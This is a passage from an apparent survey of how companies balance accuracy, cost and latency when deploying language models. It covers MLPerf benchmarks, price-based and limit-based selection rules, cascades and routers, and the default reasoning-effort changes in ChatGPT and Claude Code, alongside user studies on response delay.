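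Standards writers are still working on common definitions. IETF's *LLM Benchmarking Terminology* (2026), a draft from the internet standards body, notes that only timing at the user's end includes the network trip. It also lists the treatment of failed or truncated responses as an open issue. Leaving out requests that time out can lower p99 considerably, because they would have been among the slowest. In Patil's repeat runs at 100 requests per second, only about 2,020 of 6,000 requests finished within the measuring period, and the latency statistics cover only those.

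Software can matter more than hardware. The survey cites tests of ResNet-152, an image classifier, on one small Nvidia computer. Across the five software packages tested, the time per image ranged from 2.3 to 285 milliseconds, and accuracy differed by up to 4.6 percentage points. Number formats, warm-up runs and chip temperature can also change the results.

The survey therefore compares numbers directly only within a single paper, unless the workload, hardware, software, batching and definitions all match. By that rule, Wang and colleagues' finding that a single chain took 1.6 times as long as a vote is useful evidence, but their times in seconds cannot be compared with those Jin and colleagues measured.

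### MLPerf Inference

*MLPerf Inference*, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, specifies the model, the data and an accuracy target for each test so that results for different chips and serving software are comparable. In the server scenario, a program sends requests at random intervals, as in the queue example. The score is the highest throughput at which p99 latency stays within the limits. In the offline scenario, the system receives all the requests at once, with no latency limit, and the score is its throughput.

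The latest round, version 6.1, came out in September 2026. *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (Schilling, 2026) reports that this round was the first to include Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips. In version 6.0, MLCommons (2026) set the following p99 limits for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. The last column applies them to an answer of 1,250 tokens, the average length in the speed test.

| Scenario | First token | Each later token | Complete answer at both limits |
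|---|---|---|---|
| Server | 3.0 s | 80 ms | 103 s |
| Interactive | 2.0 s | 15 ms | 21 s |

According to NVIDIA's *AI Inference*, the accuracy target for this model is about 82.3%, which is 99% of a reference score of 83.13%. MLCommons measures accuracy on difficult questions in mathematics, science and programming, but measures speed on summaries of medical articles at low reasoning effort. The results therefore do not show how accurate the system is on the requests used to measure its speed.

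MLPerf thus treats accuracy and latency as limits and throughput as the only objective. A system that produces its first token in half a second gets no more credit than one that takes 2.9 seconds, and extra accuracy earns no credit either. Submitters therefore have good reason to use up any slack in the limits, for example by storing the model's parameters in a less precise format that runs faster. Having a single objective makes it easier to rank hardware, but a company whose own limit is one second learns little from throughput measured under a three-second limit.

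The throughput score also does not account for price, so a buyer has to divide each score by the system's price. HardverFokusz.hu's *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026) reports that a cluster of 512 AMD chips came first on DeepSeek-R1, while Nvidia's largest systems had 288 chips. On GPT-OSS-120B, Nvidia lists 1,046,150 tokens per second for 72 of its GB300 chips and 93,071 for eight of its older B200s. Each GB300 produces about 25% more tokens per second, so it is cheaper per token only if it rents for less than about 25% more.

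Entries can differ even under fixed rules. In version 6.0, Nvidia reported 1,096,770 tokens per second for GPT-OSS-120B in the server scenario and 1,046,150 offline. The server scenario's latency limit cannot make an unchanged system faster, so the two entries probably differed in other ways too. The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs* (2026) describes the results from Nvidia, AMD and Intel as only partially comparable, because the companies used different systems, models and scenarios. Scores also go out of date quickly. HardverFokusz.hu reports that software improvements alone raised some of Nvidia's results by up to 1.6 times between versions 6.0 and 6.1, which were five months apart.

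In March, MLCommons (2026) introduced MLPerf Endpoints, a benchmark that shows the trade-off between speed and throughput. Submitters test a system at different levels of concurrency, and each run records the time to first token, the throughput, the output speed for each user and the response latency. The results form a curve, such as throughput against speed per user, to which a company can apply its own limit. NVIDIA (2026) published results for version 1.0 in November.

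Submitters must measure at least seven points for each curve, according to an article from the software company Nutanix. MLCommons connects the points with steps. A straight line between two points can show performance that nobody has measured, although a company could reach the averages along it by splitting requests at random between the two set-ups. David Kanter, a co-founder of MLCommons, told Nutanix that the steps prevent errors of 20% to 30%. However, the steps may understate how well a system performs between measured points. The recorded measures don't include price, so a company that wants the cheapest system within its latency limit still has to divide the rent by the throughput at that point on the curve.

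## Ways to choose one configuration

A company that has measured its whole front still has to pick one point on it. In the earlier example, only E is dominated, so six of the seven configurations remain. The company can choose among them using three kinds of rules. It can set limits on two quantities and optimise the third. It can put a price on errors and seconds and add everything up in dollars. Or it can use a geometric rule, which picks a point from the shape of the front and needs no stated preferences.

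### Limits on two quantities

A company can set limits on two of the objectives and optimize the third, for example by choosing the cheapest configuration that meets an accuracy floor and a deadline. As proved earlier, this method can select any configuration on the front. The limits are also easy to write into a contract and to check.

A small change in a limit can cause a large change in the result. Suppose the company allows 25 cents and 20 seconds and chooses G, which is right 90% of the time. If it tightens the deadline to 19 seconds, only C and D remain, and both are right 84% of the time, so the company has given up six points of accuracy for one second, perhaps without meaning to. Limits can also leave a tie. At 25 cents and 60 seconds, A and G are equally accurate, and the company needs another rule to choose between them. If it demands 90% accuracy within 10 seconds, no configuration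 qualifies.

*The Inference Engineering Pareto Atlas* gives a measured example of how useful, and how abrupt, an accuracy floor can be. Its team tested ways of speeding up Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on three types of Nvidia chip and used a simulator to fill in the combinations they had not run. Of 36 configurations, 18 were on the Pareto front. Some of these stored the key-value cache in a crude 8-bit format and ran fast, but answered none of 200 maths questions correctly. They stayed on the front because no other configuration was faster, and only an accuracy floor removed them.

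The team required each configuration to keep at least 95% of the original model's accuracy. This excluded the cheapest working option, a version with 4-bit parameters, which got 144 questions right and needed 146. The shortfall was within the sampling error of about six questions either way. When the team accepted answers in a looser format, the 4-bit version scored 81% and the original 80%, so it would have passed.

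### Prices for errors and seconds

Prices avoid these jumps by letting a gain on one measure make up for a loss on another. Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, give each answer a reward:

r = −(C + λ_L × L + λ_E × E)

C is the cost in dollars, L is the latency in seconds, and E is 1 if the answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. λ_L is the price of latency, the dollars a user would pay to save one second. λ_E is the price of error, the dollars a user would pay to avoid one wrong answer. The average of E over many requests is the error rate, and the best configuration has the smallest average total in the brackets.

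The table applies this to the seven configurations with a price of error of $10 and three prices of latency.

| Configuration | Accuracy | Cost | Latency | Total at $0.30 a minute | Total at $0.90 a minute | Total at $3 a minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 10¢ | 30 s | $1.25 | $1.55 | $2.60 |
| B | 90% | 40¢ | 12 s | $1.46 | $1.58 | $2.00 |
| C | 84% | 3¢ | 8 s | $1.67 | $1.75 | $2.03 |
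| D | 84% | 6¢ | 3 s | $1.68 | $1.71 | $1.81 |
| E | 88% | 12¢ | 32 s | $1.48 | $1.80 | $2.92 |
| F | 95% | 60¢ | 90 s | $1.55 | $2.45 | $5.60 |
| G | 90% | 20¢ | 20 s | $1.30 | $1.50 | $2.20 |

At $0.30 per minute of waiting, A has the lowest total in its column, made up of $0.10 for the request, $0.15 for 30 seconds of waiting and $1.00 for a one-in-ten chance of a $10 error. G has the lowest total at $0.90 a minute, and D has the lowest at $3. These prices correspond to wages of $18, $54 and $180 an hour, if the person does nothing else while waiting.

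The company does not need to know its prices exactly. If an error costs $10, A is best when latency costs less than $0.60 a minute, G between $0.60 and $1.50, B between $1.50 and about $1.73, and D above that. Zellinger and Thomson recommend this kind of sensitivity table when a company is unsure of its prices, because the best model often stays the same over a wide range. The same check applies to the price of an error. With latency at $3 a minute, B is better than D once an error costs more than about $13.

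Zellinger and Thomson also put a price on not answering, which might be the cost of passing the question to a person. If that cost is $1.40, the company should use A when latency costs $0.30 a minute. When latency costs $0.90 a minute, it should pass the question to the person, because even the best configuration costs $1.50.

They reject a simpler measure, cost divided by accuracy, which is the expected spending per correct answer if a system keeps trying until it succeeds. They object that a model that fails a question may keep failing it. The measure also leaves out the cost of a wrong answer, so in the example it selects C, at 3.6 cents per correct answer, whether a wrong answer costs a cent or a million dollars.

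### Points that no price selects

The total is a weighted sum, and weighted sums can miss parts of a front. Suppose G cost 30 cents instead of 20. It would still be on the front, since it is faster than A, cheaper than B and as accurate as both. G beats A if the ten seconds it saves are worth more than the extra 20 cents, which means a price above 2 cents a second. It beats B if the extra eight seconds it takes are worth less than the 10 cents it saves, which means a price below 1.25 cents a second. No price satisfies both conditions, so a company using prices would never choose G, even though G would be the only choice under limits of 30 cents and 20 seconds.

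On a chart of cost against latency, a weighted sum can select a configuration between A and B only if that configuration lies on or below the straight line joining them. At G's latency of 20 seconds, the line is at 26.7 cents, so a weighted sum can select G if it costs 20 cents but not if it costs 30.

Zellinger and Thomson prove that varying the prices recovers the whole front, but their proof assumes that every set of limits has a matching set of prices. They acknowledge that weighted sums can miss points but argue that the problem is minor, because a company can split its requests at random between two configurations. Sending five-ninths of them to B and the rest to A gives 90% accuracy at an average of 20 seconds and 26.7 cents, which is better on average than G at 30 cents.

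Mixing does not work when each request has a deadline. If every answer must arrive within 20 seconds, answers to the four-ninths of requests that go to A arrive ten seconds late. G would deliver correct answers on time for 90% of requests and the mixture for only 50%. A promise that 99% of answers will arrive within 20 seconds also rules out this mixture, because the company could send at most 1% of its requests to A.

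### Geometric rules

A company that cannot put a price on accuracy or latency may prefer a rule that doesn't need one, such as the utopia, cube and knee rules that Jung and colleagues compared. All three require the company to put dollars, seconds and percentages on a common scale, and the choice of scale affects which configuration the company ends up with.

The table shows the first two rules applied to the seven configurations under three pairs of cost and latency limits, with cost and latency expressed as fractions of their limits.

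| Rule | 60¢ and 90 s | $1.20 and 90 s | 60¢ and 180 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utopia (nearest to the ideal) | C | D | C |
| Cube (largest volume) | D | D | C |

All seven configurations meet all three pairs of limits, so relaxing the limits gives the company no new options, but it still changes the choice. A looser cost limit makes every difference in cost count for less, so the rule gives more weight to speed. Prices do not have this problem because they carry units. If a company measures latency in minutes instead of seconds, it multiplies its price for latency by 60, and the totals stay the same.

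Both rules also choose configurations with 84% accuracy, because they barely respond to differences in accuracy. A common remedy is to rescale each measure so that the best available value is 0 and the worst is 1. Configuration A is then nearest to the ideal. But the scale depends on which configurations are on the list. If the company removes F, the most accurate and slowest configuration, the nearest one changes from A to G, even though the company was not going to use F.

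The knee also depends on how cost and latency are scaled. Suppose a company can pay for faster service, and cost in cents times latency in seconds is always 400, so an answer takes 20 seconds for 20 cents or 10 seconds for 40 cents. If cost and latency are each divided by their limits, the curve bends most sharply where the two fractions are equal. With limits of 60 cents and 60 seconds, the knee is at 20 cents and 20 seconds. If the company raises the cost limit to $2.40, the knee moves to 40 cents and 10 seconds, which doubles the cost per request even though the original cost was well below the old limit.

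On this curve, the knee is also the point you would choose if you priced latency at the cost limit divided by the time limit, which is 1 cent a second in the first case and 4 cents in the second. The knee rule therefore implies a price that nobody chose. Noise can also move the knee, as it probably did in the Cloudera simulation. Geometric rules are best used to suggest a starting point, which a person can then compare with nearby configurations.

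### Six models on hard mathematics

Zellinger and Thomson used their prices to ask when a reasoning model is worth its extra cost and delay. They tested three reasoning models (OpenAI's o3, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3 235B) and three non-reasoning models (GPT-4.1, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 405B) on 500 of the hardest questions in the MATH benchmark. The reasoning models made far fewer mistakes but cost 10 to 100 times as much per question and took up to 10 times as long.

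Whether the extra accuracy is worthwhile depends on a break-even price of error:

break-even price = (extra cost + price of latency × extra seconds) ÷ reduction in error rate

Suppose a reasoning model costs 2 cents more per query than a faster model, takes 60 seconds longer and cuts the error rate by 20 percentage points. If waiting costs nothing, the reasoning model is worth using when an error costs more than 10 cents. If waiting costs $10 a minute, an error must cost more than about $50. Model fees are so low that even a moderate price on latency outweighs them.

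The paper gives two different break-even prices for each case. When latency has no price, the break-even price is $0.01 in the abstract and conclusion but $0.20 in the results section. When latency is priced at $10 a minute, it is $10 in the introduction but $100 in the results section. The $0.20 figure comes from curves that average the three models in each group. The $0.01 figure might come from comparing the best model in each group, but Zellinger and Thomson do not explain the difference.

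The discrepancy hardly matters if waiting is free, since both figures are tiny. Zellinger and Thomson point out that a mistake that makes a worker redo a five-minute task costs more than $0.20 at any wage above about $2.40 an hour. The discrepancy matters more if waiting costs $10 a minute, because many ordinary mistakes plausibly cost between $10 and $100.

The models are old and the prices date from June 2025, so the thresholds may not hold for current models. The questions also came from the part of MATH that developers may have used for training, which could have raised the scores.

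### Estimating the price of an error

Few companies know what a mistake costs them. Zellinger and Thomson show how to estimate it for a medical diagnosis, using the cost of malpractice claims:

price of error = average payout × share of claims that involve a real error × claims per diagnosis ÷ errors per diagnosis

They take an average payout of $500,000 and assume that two-thirds of claims involve a real error. A doctor faces a claim about once every 13.5 years and makes roughly 100,000 diagnoses in that time. They assume that one diagnosis in 100 is wrong. The result is

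$500,000 × 2/3 × (1/100,000) ÷ (1/100) ≈ $333

They nevertheless describe the estimate as about $1,000, and elsewhere as between $100 and $1,000. A wide range is reasonable given the inputs. If one diagnosis in 20 were wrong, the same claims would be spread over five times as many errors and the estimate would fall to $67. If the average payout includes only claims that ended in payment, the estimate is too high.

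A larger problem is that the calculation includes only what errors cost the doctor or the insurer. Most patients harmed by an error never sue, so it omits their losses. A hospital that used $333 would be choosing its model based on its legal exposure. The method suits errors whose cost falls mainly on the company, such as those that lead to a refund or a repeated task.

### Cascades

A company can use different models for different requests. In a cascade, a small model answers first and passes the question to a larger one if its confidence is low. If C tries every request and passes 25% of them to F, the average cost is 3 + 0.25 × 60 = 18 cents and the average latency is 8 + 0.25 × 90 = 30.5 seconds.

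Accuracy depends on which requests C defers. Zellinger and Thomson give the error rate of a cascade as

e = (1 − p) × e_small + p × e_large + Cov(deferred, large model wrong) − Cov(deferred, small model wrong)

where p is the share of requests deferred and e_small and e_large are the two models' error rates. Each covariance measures how much more often deferral and error coincide than they would by chance. If C deferred at random, the error rate would be 0.75 × 16% + 0.25 × 5% = 13.25%. Now suppose the deferred quarter includes 12 of the 16 mistakes that C would make in 100 requests, and F gets three of those 25 harder requests wrong. The covariances are 0.0175 for F and 0.08 for C, so the error rate falls to 7%.

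If an error costs $10 and a minute of latency costs $0.30, this cascade costs $1.03 per request in total, compared with $1.25 for A. F alone is better once an error costs more than about $36. The averages don't show that deferred requests take 98 seconds, longer than if they had gone straight to F.

Zellinger and Thomson tested three cascades on the hardest MATH questions. Each began with one of the non-reasoning models and deferred to Qwen3 235B. They measured confidence by asking the first model whether its own answer was correct and taking the probability it gave to "yes". They set the deferral threshold on 250 questions and tested it on 250 others.

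When waiting was free, Qwen3 alone was generally better than a cascade if an error cost more than $0.10. That threshold rose to $10 when waiting cost $0.50 a minute and to $1,000 at $10 a minute. The choice of models put the cascades at a disadvantage. Qwen3 had the lowest price per token of the four models, so a cascade could save money only if its first model wrote far fewer tokens than Qwen3.

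The cascade that began with Llama 3.1 405B was an exception. It beat Qwen3 alone in most of the scenarios, including prices of error up to $10,000, although Llama 3.1 405B alone was worse than the smaller Llama 3.3 70B. Zellinger and Thomson attribute this to the model's accuracy in judging its own answers, which gave it the highest covariance between deferral and error.

However, Llama 3.1 405B also graded every model's answers in the experiment. If it consistently misses certain errors, it could approve the same wrong answer both as the cascade's first model and as the grader. Zellinger and Thomson believe this effect is limited because the grader saw the correct answer, but the grading prompt in their appendix contains only the problem and the proposed solution. If they used that prompt, the exception may largely reflect the model's agreement with its own earlier judgments.

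Other studies have found larger benefits from cascades. Bouchard (2026), in *Is Escalation Worth It?*, compared two-model cascades with single models, choosing from eight models on five benchmarks, and found that the cascades were 2.1 to 8.2 percentage points more accurate on average. Bouchard also derived a rule for cascades of three or more models: at the best thresholds, the expected gain in accuracy per additional dollar is the same at every point where one model can defer to the next. Otherwise the company could improve accuracy at the same cost by deferring more at one point and less at another.

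Thresholds are hard to transfer. Dou (2026) notes in *Conformal Cascade* that models' confidence scores are unreliable, so engineers have to tune the threshold for each pair of models and each subject. Dou's alternative uses a set of test questions to work out which answers remain plausible, and defers unless there is only one. It was more accurate than the best tuned threshold on most of the combinations of models and benchmarks Dou tested. All 18 benchmarks were multiple-choice, where listing the plausible answers is easy.

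A cascade may also raise accuracy without saving money. The learned cascade in *RLCascadeRouter* (2026) scored 3.69 points higher than GPT-5, the best single model in its pool, but cost more in total.

A router avoids the double wait by choosing one model for each request before any model answers. *LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared ten routing methods and found that several, including a commercial one, neither beat the best single model nor reliably cut cost without losing accuracy. In its tests on small models, the best single model averaged 68.0% accuracy and the best router 71.9%, according to *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026). Choosing the best model for every question would have scored 91.6%. The routers did worst on questions that only a few models could answer. When at most three models got a question right, two of the leading routers were correct less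 than a quarter of the time.

### Whether the strongest model usually wins

Zellinger and Thomson conclude that companies automating meaningful human work should usually deploy the most powerful model available, because its fees are small compared with the cost of mistakes. They suspect that researchers set cost and latency budgets because the IT industry does so through service-level objectives. They consider a cost budget the wrong approach for AI that does human work, because they expect such AI to bring in revenue.

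This advice isn't meant for popular web services, where a delay of 100 milliseconds can drive customers away, or for jobs that process large numbers of database records. In the seven-configuration example, if an error costs $1 and a second of waiting costs 10 cents, the best choice is D, one of the two least accurate. If a company is processing records overnight and an error costs 50 cents, the best choice is C, which beats A by 4 cents a record, or $400,000 over ten million records.

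Volume alone does not change which configuration is best, because the total for each request stays the same. It does change how much a company should spend on finding a cheaper one. Manoharan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Task-to-Model Optimization for Enterprise LLM Coding Assistants*, describe this situation at PayPal, where coding assistants cost millions of dollars a month and about 98% of the money goes to two of the strongest models. They sort the work by type and difficulty, then give each group the cheapest model that meets an accuracy floor and a latency ceiling. Within those limits they use a price:

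expected cost = C_new + (1 − P) × (C_old + W)

Suppose the current model costs $2 a task, a cheaper one costs $0.40, and the current model redoes any task the cheaper one fails. If each failure also costs $3 in waiting and interruption for the developer, the cheaper model saves money when it completes more than 68% of tasks. That threshold falls to 20% if the waiting and interruption cost nothing, and rises to about 87% if they cost $10.

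Manoharan and colleagues found that the cheaper model GLM-5.2 completed every easy and medium task that involved managing code versions, but only 47% of the difficult ones. On interface design, it completed 100% of the easy tasks, 50% of the medium ones and 25% of the difficult ones. They would move the three groups with perfect scores to GLM-5.2 and keep the rest on Claude Opus 4.8. Their savings figures are illustrative, and they have not yet run a live trial. The formula also assumes that the current model never fails and that someone notices every failure of the cheaper one, but a hidden bug could cost far more than an interruption.

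These results are compatible with those of Zellinger and Thomson, who drew their conclusions from hard questions only. The more accurate of two models saves, on average, the price of an error times the difference in accuracy. On easy tasks that difference can be zero, and the cheaper model is then the better choice however expensive a mistake would be.

### Searching without testing everything

All these rules require the company to have already measured its configurations, which can be expensive. If an agent uses one model to plan, another to search and a third to check the result, ten candidates for each role give 1,000 possible assignments. Testing each role separately is not enough, because a weak planner can spoil the work of a strong solver.

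Xie, He and colleagues (2026), in *Which Model for Which Role?*, published in October, search for the front without testing every assignment in full. Assignments that are expensive to use are also expensive to test, and their method, CC-Gittins, takes this into account. It works as follows:

1. It runs every assignment on four questions to get rough estimates of quality and cost.
2. Two searches then take turns choosing an assignment to test on up to four more questions. One looks for high quality and the other for low cost, and they share all the results.
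3. Each search ranks the assignments by an index, which is the guaranteed score that would make further testing of that assignment not worth its price. The index is high for assignments that look good, are still uncertain or are cheap to test.
4. When a search finds nothing worth testing, the method halves the price that it places on testing, which brings more expensive assignments into consideration.
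5. After each batch, the method recommends the assignments that no other dominates. It uses cautious estimates, lowering each quality score and raising each cost by one standard deviation.

The company can stop whenever it likes and does not have to state its prices or limits in advance. Xie and colleagues contrast this with earlier tools that optimise a fixed weighted sum, minimise cost while meeting a quality threshold or maximise accuracy within a budget.

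They tested the method by replaying recorded results from eight sets of assignments, the largest with 1,681. On one set, the method found 98% of the true front at 10% of the cost of full testing, and 97% of its recommendations were on that front. On HotpotQA, a test whose questions require several facts, it found 58% of the front at 10% of the cost and 74% at 30%.

Xie and colleagues extended the method to latency by adding one search that favours fast assignments and another that favours assignments with both high quality and low latency. They tested this version on 100 assignments for each of two tasks, at 30% of the cost of full testing.

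| Task | Recommendations on the true front | Share of the true front found |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 99.6% | 80.3% |
| MathQA (maths word problems) | 100% | 54.1% |

The recommendations are reliable but incomplete, because the cautious estimates that keep bad assignments off the list also exclude some good ones. The list suits a company that wants a few good options, but a company with strict limits might need an assignment that the search did not find.

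Part of the gap may have the same cause as the missing G. Xie and colleagues show that, in a simplified case without uncertainty, the quality search ranks assignments by quality minus a multiple of cost. Lowering the price of testing changes the multiple, but no multiple leads the search to a point that weighted sums cannot reach. The method can still recommend such a point if the other tests happen to cover it, but Xie and colleagues do not guarantee that the method finds the whole front.

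The method also uses the same model in each role for every request, so it does not cover cascades or retries. The latencies are model times recorded on a fixed set of questions, so a company would have to measure them again under its own traffic before comparing them with a deadline.

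## How companies set the balance in their products

The case for treating accuracy, cost and latency as joint objectives depends on cost and latency limiting what a company can deploy. In 2025 and 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each moved many users to a faster, less accurate default, and Anthropic reversed its change a month later.

### Automatic reasoning in ChatGPT

Until August 2025, ChatGPT users who wanted a slower reasoning model had to pick it from a menu. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* announced a router that automatically sent most questions to an efficient model and harder ones to a reasoning model.

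The router increased the use of reasoning. According to figures from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, quoted in Willison (2025), the share of free users who used a reasoning model on a given day rose from under 1% to 7%, and the share of Plus subscribers rose from 7% to 24%. Few people had changed the setting themselves, so how much reasoning they got depended largely on the default.

On December 11, 2025, OpenAI ended automatic switching between models for free users and for subscribers to Go, a $5-a-month plan. These users then got GPT-5.2 Instant unless they manually selected a reasoning model. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* quotes the release note.

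OpenAI may have rolled back ChatGPT's model router for most users to save money, time or both. WIRED's *OpenAI Rolls Back ChatGPT's Model Router System for Most Users* (2025) describes GPT-5.2 Instant as the fastest and cheapest model to serve in its series. The evidence that delay drove users away comes from one unnamed source, who told WIRED that the router had reduced the number of daily users because reasoning took too long, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*. Gizmodo's headline gives cost as the motive. Either motive would favour GPT-5.2 Instant, so the decision suggests that cost or latency limited OpenAI's choice but doesn't show which.

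Paying users kept the router for longer. On March 17, 2026, OpenAI made it an optional setting for them, according to the copy of its release note in Devicebase's *Updates to the model picker in ChatGPT* (2026). By late October, users chose a thinking level on a slider, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*. Only the Business plan still offered a setting that let ChatGPT automatically think for longer.

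OpenAI also rations reasoning by plan. Free and Go users get unlimited everyday text chats with GPT-5.6 Luna, the cheapest model in its family, and can have it reason for longer. Subscribers to the $200 Pro plan get a weekly allowance of GPT-6 Pro. When they use it up, ChatGPT switches them to an older model at medium effort, so they lose accuracy instead of paying more.

### The default effort in Claude Code

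Anthropic made a similar trade in Claude Code, its coding agent, and described it in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. In February 2026, the company released Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code with high reasoning effort as the default. Some users reported that the model occasionally thought for so long that the program seemed to have frozen. On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default to medium.

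In March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default effort level from high to medium. In its tests, medium effort was slightly less capable but much faster on most tasks, and it avoided the occasional very long waits. It also used up subscribers' allowances more slowly. Users soon complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic added a notice at startup and a more visible effort selector, but most users stayed on medium. Anthropic restored high effort as the default on April 7 and later called the March change "the wrong tradeoff."

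Anthropic describes the effort levels as points on a curve of performance against compute. It used the curve to decide which levels to offer, and waiting times and allowances to choose the default. Critics of performance-compute curves recommend separating the decisions this way, but doing so didn't prevent a bad choice.

The company made two other changes that spring to save time or tokens, and both reduced quality.

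| Change in 2026 | Intended saving | Result | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 4: default effort cut to medium | Shorter waits, fewer tokens | Complaints of lower intelligence | April 7 |
| March 26: old reasoning deleted after an hour's idleness | Faster, cheaper return to a session | A bug deleted reasoning at every later turn | April 10 |
| April 16: instruction to keep replies short | Fewer output tokens | A 3% drop on one coding evaluation | April 20 |

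The March 26 change made both accuracy and cost worse. The model lost the reasons for its earlier decisions, and the constant deletions meant that requests no longer matched the cached text. Anthropic believes these cache misses explain why some users' allowances ran out faster than expected. The company had tested the April instruction for several weeks without finding a problem, and only a broader set of evaluations revealed the drop.

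According to Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026), some users speculated that Anthropic had weakened Claude to control costs or free computing capacity for newer models. Anthropic denied that a shortage of compute caused the change in effort. Fortune (2026) reported that Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, planned to test high effort as the default for business customers "even if it comes at the cost of additional tokens and latency."

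The complaints are evidence that many programmers value accuracy over speed, but they don't show how many. Those who kept medium effort may have liked it or never noticed the setting. Fortune also reported that people on the Pro plan couldn't change the default in Anthropic's desktop app, so they had no way to show a preference.

### Allowances as a form of cost

A subscriber pays a fixed monthly fee, so each request costs nothing extra until the allowance runs out. The provider pays for the computation and uses the allowance to limit that cost. For heavy users, cost therefore limits how much work they can do with the product.

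In October 2026, heavy users of OpenAI's products complained that the models were slow and their allowances small, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 in *OpenAI宣布GPT-6提速50%，额度却被锤只有Claude的1/5* (2026). OpenAI addressed speed first, announcing that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol would run about 50% faster for subscribers. It said speeds would rise from 30 to 50 tokens per second, which is an increase of about 67%. Many commenters said they would rather have had their allowances reset.

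On October 29, OpenAI doubled the allowance for its office and coding agents on two Pro plans and cancelled a planned cut on a third (OpenAI, *ChatGPT release notes*, 2026). A month later, the company admitted that it had been undercounting usage since GPT-6.2 launched. *ChatGPT's GPT-6.2 honeymoon is over* (Barlow, 2026) reported that after the correction paying users could reach their limits up to 40% faster. An allowance that runs out 40% faster covers about 71% as much work as before (1 ÷ 1.4).

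OpenAI decided that from December advanced reasoning, office agents and coding agents would share one allowance, while fast everyday chat would stay outside it. Some paying users said they were considering cancelling, according to *ChatGPT即将到来的大更新，为何让老用户集体破防* (2026) from the Chinese outlet 爱范儿.

The October speed-up changed only the wait, while the November correction changed only the cost. The reactions suggest that the allowance limited heavy users more than the wait did, although people who post complaints are not a representative sample.

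### How delay changes what users do

Experiments can isolate the effect of waiting, whereas product changes usually alter quality or price at the same time. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 240 people to an assistant whose answers began after 2, 9 or 20 seconds. The text then appeared at the same speed for everyone. Participants used the assistant for writing tasks, such as inventing a slogan, or for advice, such as weighing up a job offer.

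The delay had no detectable effect on how many prompts people sent, but longer waits improved their opinion of the answers. On a seven-point scale, they rated the answers' thoughtfulness at 5.76 after a 2-second wait, 6.09 after 9 seconds and 6.11 after 20 seconds. About three in ten of those who noticed a delay took it as a sign that the AI was thinking.

These results probably understate the harm that delay does to a product. Tan and colleagues paid their participants to finish three tasks, so giving up meant losing the money, whereas a customer can just leave. Delay may also do more harm in conversation than in written work. In *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (2025), longer delays made people feel less engaged and less willing to talk to the agent again.

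Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Worth the Wait?*, studied people who were free to leave. Their main source was compar:IA, a French government website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and can vote for the better answer. Comparing fast and slow answers directly would be misleading, because hard questions tend to produce slow answers. Chen and colleagues instead worked in two steps:

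1. They measured how long each answer took relative to what was usual for that model, in that month, at that length.
2. They estimated how much of the delay came from congestion, using the speed of the same model's answers to other visitors on the same day. A visitor's question cannot affect how slowly the model answers everyone else.

Across 324,029 conversations, doubling the wait lowered the chance of a second question by about 1.3 percentage points, from a base of 23.1%. The estimate based on congestion was similar but much less precise, and the effect it measures could be close to zero.

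Most of the loss came from the longest waits. Visitors were about equally likely to continue across the fastest 80% of conversations, where typical waits were 10 to 40 seconds. In the slowest 10%, where the typical wait was 111 seconds, they were 3.6 percentage points less likely to continue than in the fastest 10%. A company could therefore let answers on such a site take 40 seconds, but not two minutes, without losing many visitors.

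That threshold does not apply to every product. Chen and colleagues found a similar effect in 4.4 million ChatGPT replies from a free public service, where the median reply took only 6 seconds. Most of the drop came between the fastest tenth of replies and the next tenth. The effect was clear for GPT-3.5 but weak or absent for GPT-4-class models, so users may wait more patiently for a better model. Some people stop because they have their answer, so stopping isn't always a loss.

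In compar:IA votes where both answers appeared gradually on screen, the slower answer was about as likely to win as the faster one, and the data rule out a gain of more than about 1.4 points from taking twice as long. A company that relies on ratings alone could therefore conclude that delay is harmless while its users ask fewer questions.

The site also showed that an answer can arrive too fast. To save money, it sometimes replayed a stored answer, which typically filled the screen in 0.3 seconds. Chen and colleagues compared 265 texts that visitors had seen both live and replayed. The same text won 57% of its decisive votes when it appeared as the model wrote it and 29% when it appeared all at once. Voters were also more likely to call the replayed text incorrect. The questions were mostly short and common, but the result suggests that companies should show cached answers at a readable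 pace.

### How long companies let agents take

Agents that work in the background are the best evidence that low latency is not always a priority. Pan and colleagues found in a survey that 66% of deployed agents could take minutes or longer, and that 17% had no set time limit. Fifteen of the 20 teams they interviewed ran agents that could work while nobody waited, and some processed requests in hourly or overnight batches. One such agent prepares insurance approvals for doctors. The teams reported that agents taking minutes were still about ten times as fast as people doing the same work.

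Only 53 people answered the question about time limits, so the margin of error on the 66% is about 13 points. The respondents came largely from the researchers' professional networks and events for people who build agents. The survey closed in October 2025, before many of the products described above existed.

The more serious problem is that the survey covered only agents that companies had already deployed or were piloting. Suppose 100 companies want an agent, but 50 of them need an answer within five seconds and no sufficiently accurate agent is that fast. If the other 50 deploy theirs, a survey will find that long waits are acceptable for every deployed agent, even though latency ruled out half the possible products. The high tolerance for latency that Pan and colleagues found is therefore good evidence about existing agents but weak evidence about the ones companies would like to build.

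As a partial example, two teams in their interviews had built voice agents, which must reply at the speed of human conversation. Latency was the teams' main difficulty in deployment.

### Teams of purchased and self-hosted models

A company that cannot afford a strong model for everything can still use one for some tasks. Pan and colleagues found that 59% of deployed agents used several models, and one reason was to send simple subtasks to cheaper ones. In *Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments*, Jiang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) measured how much this can save when a company also runs some of the models on its own or rented machines.

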